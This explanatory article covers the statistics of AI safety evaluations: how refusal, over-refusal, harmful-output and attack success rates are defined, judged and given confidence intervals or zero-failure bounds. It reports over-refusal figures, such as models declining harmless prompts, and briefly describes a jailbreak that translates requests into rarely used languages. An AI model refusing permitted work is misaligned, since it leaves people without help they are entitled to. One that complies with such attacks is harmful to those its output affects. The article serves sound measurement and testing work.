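# Statistical analysis of refusal and harmful-output rates in AI safety evaluations

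## What refusal and harmful-output rates measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in training to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. To check this, developers and outside testers send a model a list of prompts, label every response, and report as a percentage how often the model refused, how often it produced harmful text, or how often an attack on it succeeded. Companies publish these percentages in safety documents for new models, and researchers use them to rank models and attacks.

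Like an opinion poll result, a refusal or harmful-output rate comes from a limited sample and depends on the wording of the questions, and readers want it to hold for cases outside the sample.

### From prompt to percentage

Take a single prompt. A tester sends it to the model under fixed settings, among them the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The model returns a response. A judge (a person, a classifier or a second language model) reads the response and answers one question with 1 for yes or 0 for no, for instance whether the text contains the harmful content that the prompt asked for. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response as $R = L(P)$, where $L$ is the system and $P$ the prompt, and the verdict as $J(R; P)$. The average verdict over $n$ prompts is the rate:

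$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

A tester who draws several responses to each prompt averages within the prompt first, then across prompts.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. On harmless prompts, where refusing is a mistake, it is called the over-refusal rate. The harmful-output rate is the share of responses that contain the harmful content under test. When someone has altered the prompts to get past the model's refusals, researchers call that share the attack success rate (ASR). *SafeStart* (2026) uses a simple version, the share of 472 requests whose response Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, labels harmful.

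### The quantity behind the percentage

Nobody cares much about 472 particular requests. Readers want to know what the model does with requests like them, and statisticians have a word for the exact quantity in the world that a measured rate should estimate: the estimand. For attack success, Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the probability that a harmful prompt from some population draws a response that truly meets the criteria for harm:

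$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(P); P) = 1 \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of prompts and $s$ is an ideal verdict, such as an expert reading of a company's usage policy, which testers generally cannot obtain for every response. Testers use the judge $J$ in place of $s$ and their own list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$. On this argument, two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer when their estimands can be meaningfully compared and each ASR validly measures its own estimand. The same idea appears outside safety testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's error on the test set from its expected error on new cases from the same population, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats evaluating models as inference about a population mean.

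Few safety prompt sets are random samples from a defined population. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company built its main safety benchmark around conversations that existing models handled badly, so error rates on it do not represent average traffic. A 5% failure rate on such a set would not mean that 5% of users' conversations go wrong.

The estimand also depends on what is being tested. OpenAI ran the same benchmark without the safeguards used in its products, so the result describes the model alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests over to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so testers of general ability had to decide how to score these fallback answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis included all the fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them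 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are defensible, because including fallback answers measures the service a customer gets, while counting refusals as failures measures Fable 5 itself.

The per-prompt probability is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour on a fresh sample. The expected rate on a list of prompts is the mean of these probabilities, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same mean. An average of 0.2 can arise when a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, or when every prompt works one time in five. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 13B Chat at each of several dozen settings. The average stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the per-prompt probabilities spread out as the temperature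 rose. Many prompts became less likely to work, while others moved from practically zero to a small positive chance. These differences matter when someone can retry a prompt, because repeated attempts make a prompt that works only occasionally more likely to succeed at least once.

Four things can move a rate when the model itself has not changed.

- **The choice of prompts.** A different list has different per-prompt probabilities.
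- **Sampling.** The same list gives different responses on each run. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests three times to GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent, software that equips a language model for drug research. With one rewording of the requests the ASR came out at 50%, 30% and 26%. That was the widest spread among their main results, but most evaluations make a single run and would have reported one of the three. The spread also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests and from the judges, since both stayed the same in all three runs.
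- **The judge.** Judges make mistakes, and not equally often on every model.
- **Rerun noise.** Chouldechova and colleagues told a model always to pick its likeliest next word, which should give identical text every time. Some responses still diverged after a sentence or so. They suspect the splitting of the model over several graphics processors and the low-precision number format.

### Whether the prompts are harmful

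More sampling will not reveal whether the prompts in a test set actually ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of attacks, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that companies such as OpenAI and Google forbid. With no attack applied, these prompts succeeded at a rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, the lowest and highest rates in the comparison. In some categories the rate was between 0.8 and 0.94. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful.

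The prompts support the second explanation. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. The team also compared all ten prompts in the political activities category with OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A common flaw is that prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model can reply yes and ask for details without breaking any rule. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and taken this as a sign that attacks work despite OpenAI's ban. But a model that answered all ten prompts would score 100% while clearly violating the policy only once.

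The split of one, seven and two is one team's reading of a policy that OpenAI has since rewritten, and the team published a prompt-by-prompt reading for this category only. A reader who interprets the policy's word "facilitate" broadly could count all seven borderline prompts as harmful, but two of the ten prompts would still not qualify. Adding more prompts of the same sort would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

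### Refusal and harm are not complements

A harmful-output rate of 3% does not always mean a refusal rate of 97%, but it does under keyword matching, a common scoring method. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so the attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate must add up to 100%. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) reports this measure as a refusal rate, while other papers report it as ASR.

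Counting every response that isn't a refusal as harmful can overstate how often an attack succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that relies on translation into rarely used languages, with 50 requests to each of three models. Keyword matching counted 144 of the 150 responses as successes (96.0%), while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). When they read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

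At least three labels are necessary, then. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use these:

- **Refusal**: the model declines, evades the prompt or states that it cannot help.
- **Safe compliance**: the model responds, and the response is benign, helpful or a safe correction of a harmful premise.
- **Unsafe compliance**: the model generates, agrees with or assists in harmful content.

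On harmful prompts, the shares of refusals, safe compliance and harmful outputs add up to 100%. Subtracting the harmful-output rate from 100% therefore gives the refusal rate plus the safe-compliance rate, not the refusal rate alone.

A model can give many responses that are neither refusals nor harmful. Lee and colleagues sent GPT-6-Luna their 50 explicitly harmful chemistry requests as written, in three runs, without any surrounding software. In October 2026 they reported a mean ASR of 2.7% and a mean refusal rate of 46.0%, or 4 harmful responses and 69 refusals out of 150. At least 77 responses were therefore neither. A keyword detector counted the refusals and three language-model judges decided on harm, so some of the 77 may be refusals in unusual words. Others may be incomplete or technically wrong answers, but the published totals are not detailed enough to tell how many. This affects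 how reassuring the 2.7% is, because a model that tries to help and gets the chemistry wrong also has a low ASR. Lee and colleagues doubt that such errors will protect anyone for long as models improve.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal on harmless prompts with harmful compliance on toxic ones in 21 models with public weights. The two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.032$). On the benchmark OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and complied with 0.16%, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That is a stronger claim than 21 models can support, since a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Their two judges also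 disagreed substantially about harmful compliance, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The results for individual models are better evidence than the correlation, and Airavata's alone show that a model can refuse often without being safe.

Some developers report safety and over-refusal separately. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Luna 0.985 for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts and 0.958 for not over-refusing benign ones. Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's harmless responses to harmful requests and its over-refusals of benign ones. A high safety score from either developer does not mean that the model usually refuses.

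Three labels may still be too few. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tests whether models help people treat serious illness without a doctor. It labels responses SAFE, LEAKY or UNSAFE, where LEAKY responses disclose relevant drug information without recommending anything. Because a rate requires a binary outcome, Jamil and Schmitt ran their main analyses twice, counting LEAKY responses as safe in one and unsafe in the other.

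### Empty, blocked and cut-off responses

Some prompts don't get a proper answer. The provider's filter may block the response, the request may fail with an error, or the model may reach its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If testers don't set a rule for these cases, how they are handled depends on the default behavior of the testers' code.

How a test handles errors and unfinished responses can change its results substantially. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with a budget of five tokens, run through a service that required at least 16. All 2,189 requests returned an error message, the scoring code searched the error messages for answer letters, and the model scored 0.3%. With a budget of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. The effect is usually less obvious in safety testing. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier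 Scale?* (2026) reports a model that refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts and ran out of tokens on 21 more. Its over-refusal rate is 5%, or 26% if everything short of an answer counts as a refusal. On 150 harmful prompts, the same study reports 138 refusals, 5 answers and 7 unfinished responses, so the refusal rate is 92.0% with the unfinished responses in the denominator and 96.5% without them.

Length limits can also make a stable refusal rate less informative. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), the refusal rate on benign prompts stayed between 40.49% and 41.32% across five training runs. But 70.08% of the responses to those prompts reached the 200-token limit, so the stable rate does not show that the model gave complete or useful answers to the prompts it did not refuse.

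Under one workable set of rules, an error message does not count as a response. The tester resends the identical request and reports it as missing if it keeps failing. Jamil and Schmitt allowed retries only for technical failures, never because of what a response contained. A block by the provider counts as a refusal by the system, even if some text got through. *GlobeBench* (2026) identifies blocks by the stop reason that the provider returns. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates these system-level refusals from refusals in the model's own words, which is sensible when the estimand concerns the model. A cut-off or empty response gets its own label and stays in the denominator. The judge should still read any text in a cut-off response, because harmful content can come before the cut. The report should give the count for every label so that readers who prefer another rule can recompute the rate.

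### Two invented models

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each give one response to the same 400 harmful prompts. A produces harmful output on 12 prompts (3.0%) and B on 4 (1.0%).

| | B harmful | B not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **A not harmful** | 2 | 386 | 388 |
| **Total** | 4 | 396 | 400 |

Both models fail on 2 prompts, only A fails on 10, and only B fails on 2. The rates would still be 3.0% and 1.0% if A had failed on all four prompts that B failed on, or on none of them. *SafeStart* keeps the pairing when it compares a model before and after a change, counting the prompts whose responses go from safe to harmful separately from those whose responses go from harmful to safe.

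The **odds** of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, $p/(1-p)$. If 12 of 400 outputs are harmful, the odds of a harmful output are 12 to 388, or 0.031. This is close to the rate of 0.030 because the rate is so low.

The **log-odds**, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It equals 0 at a rate of 50% and ranges from minus to plus infinity. The log-odds are −3.48 for A and −4.60 for B.

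The **standard error** of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the evaluation. For a rate from $n$ independent prompts, it is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.85 percentage points for A and 0.50 for B.

A **confidence interval** is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. That percentage describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, while any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

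## Confidence intervals for a single rate

The textbook confidence interval for a rate extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured value:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The 95% Wald interval for a single rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations varies from sample to sample roughly along a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the interval for language model evaluations, assuming that the questions are numerous and drawn at random from a much larger population.

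For the two invented models, the formula gives 1.33% to 4.67% for A (12 harmful outputs on 400 prompts) and 0.02% to 1.98% for B (4 on 400). If B had produced 3 harmful outputs, the lower limit would have been −0.1%, which is not a possible rate.

### How the textbook interval fails near zero

At 0 failures the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies that the model never fails. If a model's true harmful-output rate is 0.5%, the chance that all 400 prompts pass is $0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$, so about 13% of 400-prompt evaluations of this model would report a rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

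Published safety results can have missing error bars or intervals that extend past 100%. In the system card that covers Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the model's over-refusal rate without a system prompt as 0%, with no error bar, compared with 0.01% (± 0.01%) for the older Fable 5. Its harmless rate on child safety requests is 99.90% (± 0.15%), which puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. The tables don't give the number of prompts, so a reader can't calculate how high the true over-refusal rate could plausibly be when the observed rate is 0%.

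The Wald interval also fails at nonzero counts. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly with sample size to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

Coverage drops between 591 and 592 trials because failures come in whole numbers, so only a few different intervals are likely at a low rate. With exactly one failure, the interval ends just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. About 15% of repetitions produce exactly one failure, and at 592 trials all of their intervals miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as about 87% under the common advice to use the Wald interval only when at least five failures are expected.

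### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

Three alternatives still give a sensible answer at 0 failures. (An interval built on the log-odds doesn't, at least without an adjustment, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

The **Wilson interval** uses the same bell curve but takes the standard error from a different place. The Wald formula computes it at the measured rate. Wilson's method goes through every candidate true rate $p$, computes the standard error at that candidate, and keeps the candidate if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

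$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the limits. With $z = 1.96$ and $k$ failures, they are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is the failure rate after adding about 3.84 imaginary prompts, half of them failures. For model B, with 4 failures in 400 prompts, the centre is $(4+1.92)/403.84 = 1.47\%$ and the half-width is 1.08 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%. For model A it runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. With 0 failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 0.95% for 400 prompts.

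The **Clopper-Pearson interval** does without the bell curve and works from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count in $n$ independent trials. Its upper limit is the true rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would. Software finds both as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

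$$\left[\,B_{0.025}(k,\; n-k+1),\;\; B_{0.975}(k+1,\; n-k)\,\right]$$

When $k=0$ the lower limit is 0. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate and sample size, as long as the trials are independent and share one rate. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95%, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". The limits also don't converge smoothly on the true rate as the sample grows. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computed them at the 99% level for language model responses and found that they changed abruptly with sample size.

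The **Beta posterior interval** is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the evaluation, and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1)$, and the interval lies between its 2.5% and 97.5% points:

$$\left[\,B_{0.025}(k+1,\; n-k+1),\;\; B_{0.975}(k+1,\; n-k+1)\,\right]$$

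Given a uniform prior and the observed data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the 95% credible interval, which is what many people wrongly think a confidence interval means. The credible interval's coverage is 95% on average over rates drawn from the prior, but it isn't guaranteed to be 95% at any particular true rate. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which adds half a failure and half a success to the data instead of one of each.

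| 95% interval | 12 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.33% to 4.67% | 0.02% to 1.98% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.72% to 5.17% | 0.39% to 2.54% | 0% to 0.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.56% to 5.18% | 0.27% to 2.54% | 0% to 0.92% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 1.74% to 5.17% | 0.41% to 2.53% | 0.01% to 0.92% |

The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals have nearly the same upper limit, which matters most for a safety claim, and differ mainly in the lower limit. For model B, which had a measured rate of 1%, all three include a true rate of 2.5%, while the Wald interval ends below 2%.

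The Beta entry for 0 failures is flawed because it starts slightly above zero, which excludes a true failure rate of zero. Brown and colleagues fix this for the Jeffreys version by setting the lower limit to 0 whenever the count is 0, and a tester should do the same with the uniform prior.

For calculation by hand, Brown and colleagues suggest a fourth method, the Agresti-Coull interval, for samples above 40. A tester adds two failures and two successes, then applies the Wald formula to the adjusted counts. Model B's count becomes 6 of 404, which gives an interval of 0.31% to 2.66%, a little wider than the Wilson interval.

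### Simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They treated the questions as independent, with the same chance of success on each. They applied the Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta methods to every dataset, along with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results with replacement (10,000 times here) and takes the interval from the spread of the resampled averages. Coverage barely changed across five random seeds.

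At 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. With 0 failures, the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does, because resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even in the smallest samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Beta intervals. They consider the Wald interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe.

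The 2.5-point shortfall doesn't show that 100 prompts are nearly enough to use the textbook formula in safety evaluations. The simulation spread true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%, whereas many harmful-output rates for current models are. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% success rate is equivalent to a 5% failure rate, so none of the fixed rates was closer than 5 points to 0% or 100%.

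The design also favours the Beta interval because the true rates were drawn from a uniform distribution, which is the interval's prior. This guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly with more data.

Near zero no simulation is necessary, because the binomial distribution gives the coverage of each method exactly:

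| Prompts | True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.04% | 15% | 85% | 99% | 85% |

With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the Wald interval misses the true rate in 37% of evaluations, about five times the 7.5% average in the simulation. Nearly all of these misses occur when an evaluation has 0 failures. The interval's coverage approaches zero as the true rate does. The simulation's finding that the Wald interval performs poorly therefore applies to safety testing too, but its 92.5% average coverage is far too high an estimate for such low rates.

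A 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time when there are few runs and the rate is near 0 or 1. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals on biology prompts, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are near 0 or 1, where it says their coverage stays close to the stated level. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the same claim for as few as three runs. But with three runs and a true failure rate of 6%, a single failure produces an interval that starts just above 6%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when none of the three runs fails, which happens 83% of the time.

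Brown and colleagues found this dip at every sample size. In large samples it occurs at a true rate of about $0.1765/n$, where coverage is 83.8%. For 400 prompts that rate is 0.044%, which explains the 85% in the last row of the table. To correct the dip, they reduce the Wilson interval's lower limit when there are one, two or three failures. After one failure, that limit becomes $0.051/n$. Even without this correction, coverage in large samples stays at about 92% or better once the expected number of failures is at least one.

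When the Wald interval misses, it lies below the true rate, which makes a model look safer than it is. In the cases in the table, the Wilson and Beta intervals miss because a few unlucky failures push the whole interval above the true rate, which makes the model look worse than it is. A safety team can tolerate that error more easily, although it matters to someone trying to show that a new model is not perfect. Wilson is therefore a good default for describing a rate. When a decision depends on the claim that a rate is below some limit, the Clopper-Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage is worth the extra width.

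### What zero failures shows

Suppose an evaluation finds no harmful output at all. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate need not be. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out that a true rate of 0.5% gives a clean run of 1,000 trials about 0.7% of the time. What a clean run does provide is an upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Rates at which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it equals 5%:

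$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When none of n trials produces an event, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the event's rate at about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors use it for complications they have not yet observed, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Eypasch and colleagues, who argued in 1995 for reporting such upper bounds.

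For 0 failures in 400, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.746%, and the rule of three gives 0.75%. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the first table ends at 0.92% because it allows 2.5% error on each side. With 0 failures, the lower limit is 0 and cannot exceed the true rate, so a one-sided bound can allow the full 5% error on the upper side. A report should state whether its upper limit is one-sided or two-sided.

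Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, bounds the rate at 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test suites in that study, the bound is 0.14%. Turned around, the formula gives the number of failure-free prompts necessary to put the rate below a limit $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

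Rounded up to whole prompts, a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% requires 299 prompts with no failures, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the limit therefore requires about ten times as many prompts. Smaller runs with no failures provide little information about rare failures. By Kaur's figures, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and all 2,100 prompts 12.2% of the time.

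Requiring zero failures in 2,995 prompts limits the risk of false assurance, but a safe model can easily fail the test. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only about 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, its true rate would have to be around 0.0035%, almost thirty times below the limit. A team that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test, since allowing one failure raises the number of prompts needed for the same claim to about 4,740.

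The team has to choose the number of prompts and the number of failures allowed before testing. Suppose it plans to run 2,995 prompts with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 prompts with one failure allowed. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% can then pass at either stage, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### What the bound assumes about the prompts

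A bound of 0.1% is a bound on some particular rate, and which rate depends on how the prompts came about.

It holds most securely for the test list itself. The formula seems to require that every prompt has the same chance of failing, which no real list satisfies, but unequal chances don't hurt. If prompt $i$ has per-prompt probability $p_i$, and the average over the list is $\bar p$, the chance of a clean run is

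$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \;\le\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

Two prompts with failure probabilities of 0 and 0.2 both pass 80% of the time, compared with 81% if each has a failure probability of 0.1. The formula assumes equal probabilities, so when they differ, a run with no failures is slightly less likely than the formula predicts, and the bound on the list's average failure rate is conservative. The bound still requires an accurate judge and independent responses.

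Extending the bound to requests outside the list requires Miller's assumption that the prompts were drawn independently and at random from a population. Prompts written from one template violate independence, because a model that fails on one tends to fail on the others. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of whether models step in to protect someone, is an extreme case. It counted several behaviours in 30 responses per condition to a single scenario. Where a behaviour never appeared, its Wilson interval ran from 0% to 11.4%, and the study warns against using such intervals to draw conclusions about other scenarios. Thirty thousand responses to that scenario would have given a much narrower interval, but it would still have applied only to that scenario.

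Even a perfect random sample only supports claims about the population it came from. Kaur states formally that a run with no failures on prompts from a test distribution bounds the average harm under that distribution, but places no upper bound on harm in real use without an assumption that links the two. For example, if a model fails on half of all requests in one language, and that language makes up a tenth of real traffic but none of the test set, the model can pass all 2,995 test prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.1%, and still fail on 5% of real requests.

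Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries, by two measures of text similarity. This is weak evidence about malicious use, as Kaur acknowledges, because the queries came from ordinary users, and prompts designed to provoke harm should differ from theirs.

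Testers often reply that the bound is conservative because their prompts are harder than real ones. That can be right, and it requires only that the model fail no more often on real requests than on test prompts, which is a weaker assumption than random sampling from real traffic. But prompts are usually hard because earlier models failed on them. A new model may have learned to handle those kinds of requests and still fail on kinds that nobody thought to include, and clean results on the old kinds would not reveal this.

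## Repeated answers and related prompts

The intervals for model A, which produced 12 harmful outputs on 400 prompts, treat the 400 labels as independent, but in many test sets they aren't. To get 400 labels, a tester might fill each of 40 templates with ten topics, or collect ten answers to each of 40 prompts. Prompts from the same template tend to get the same label, as do answers to the same prompt, so each new label in a group partly repeats the information in the earlier ones.

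### The design effect

The within-group correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance in the labels that comes from differences between groups. At $\rho = 0$, two labels from one group are no more alike than two labels from different groups. At $\rho = 1$, every group is entirely harmful or entirely harmless. With $m$ labels in each group, the variance of the measured rate exceeds that of an independent sample of the same size by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

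$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 40 groups of 10 with $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The 400 labels carry about as much information as $400/3.7 \approx 108$ independent prompts, and the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7} \approx 1.92$, from 0.85 to 1.64 percentage points for model A. Replacing 400 with 108 in the Wilson formula and keeping the measured rate of 3% gives a rough interval of 1.1% to 8.2%, compared with 1.7% to 5.2% when treating the labels as independent.

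A test with no failures gives no evidence about $\rho$, since a list of zeros looks the same whatever the correlation. A cautious tester can count groups instead of labels. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that 40 independently chosen groups contain no failures is at most $(1-p)^{40}$, however strongly labels within a group are correlated. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is then 7.2%, compared with 0.75% for 400 independent prompts.

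The size of $\rho$ depends on the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, $\rho$ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

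On the maths problems, the textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but Qiu measured a ratio of 3.52. The 100 templates made up a large part of the available pool, which made their score unusually stable. Correcting for the size of the pool raised the prediction to 3.49.

### What more answers can and cannot reduce

Miller separates the uncertainty in a score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from chance in the answers. Let $x_i$ be the per-prompt probability for prompt $i$. With $n$ independently drawn prompts and $K$ answers to each,

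$$\text{Var}(\text{rate}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance between prompts, and $\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]$ is the average variance within a prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the within-prompt term in the equation. For yes/no labels, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, and $\rho$ is the between-prompt share of that total. Substituting $\rho$ into the equation gives the design effect again with $m = K$, so the same formula applies to ten answers per prompt and ten prompts per template.

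If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the within-prompt part of the variance is zero, and 40 prompts give a standard error of 6.3 percentage points however many answers the tester collects from each. If instead every prompt works one time in five, the between-prompt part is zero, and ten answers to each of 40 prompts give the same standard error as one answer to each of 400 prompts, 2.0 points.

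Miller considers a case between these extremes, where the per-prompt probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. Miller advises adding no more answers once the within-prompt variance divided by $K$ is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. At $\rho = 0.3$, 40 prompts can never give more precision than $40/0.3 \approx 133$ independent prompts, and ten answers to each give the precision of about 108.

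Resampling doesn't change the refusal label for most prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) every time. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89.3% got fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did.

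Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough, because for Llama 3.1 8B a single answer matched the label from many answers only 92.5% of the time. This is a good reason to resample when identifying which prompts fail, but a weaker one when estimating the average rate. A prompt that fails one time in five counts as a failure in one run out of five, so the average over single answers is still unbiased. With a budget of 400 answers, 400 prompts answered once give a more precise average than 40 prompts answered ten times. Repeated answers are still useful because good prompts are often scarce while more answers are easy to generate, and because a tester with one answer per prompt can't separate the variance between prompts from the variance between answers to the same prompt.

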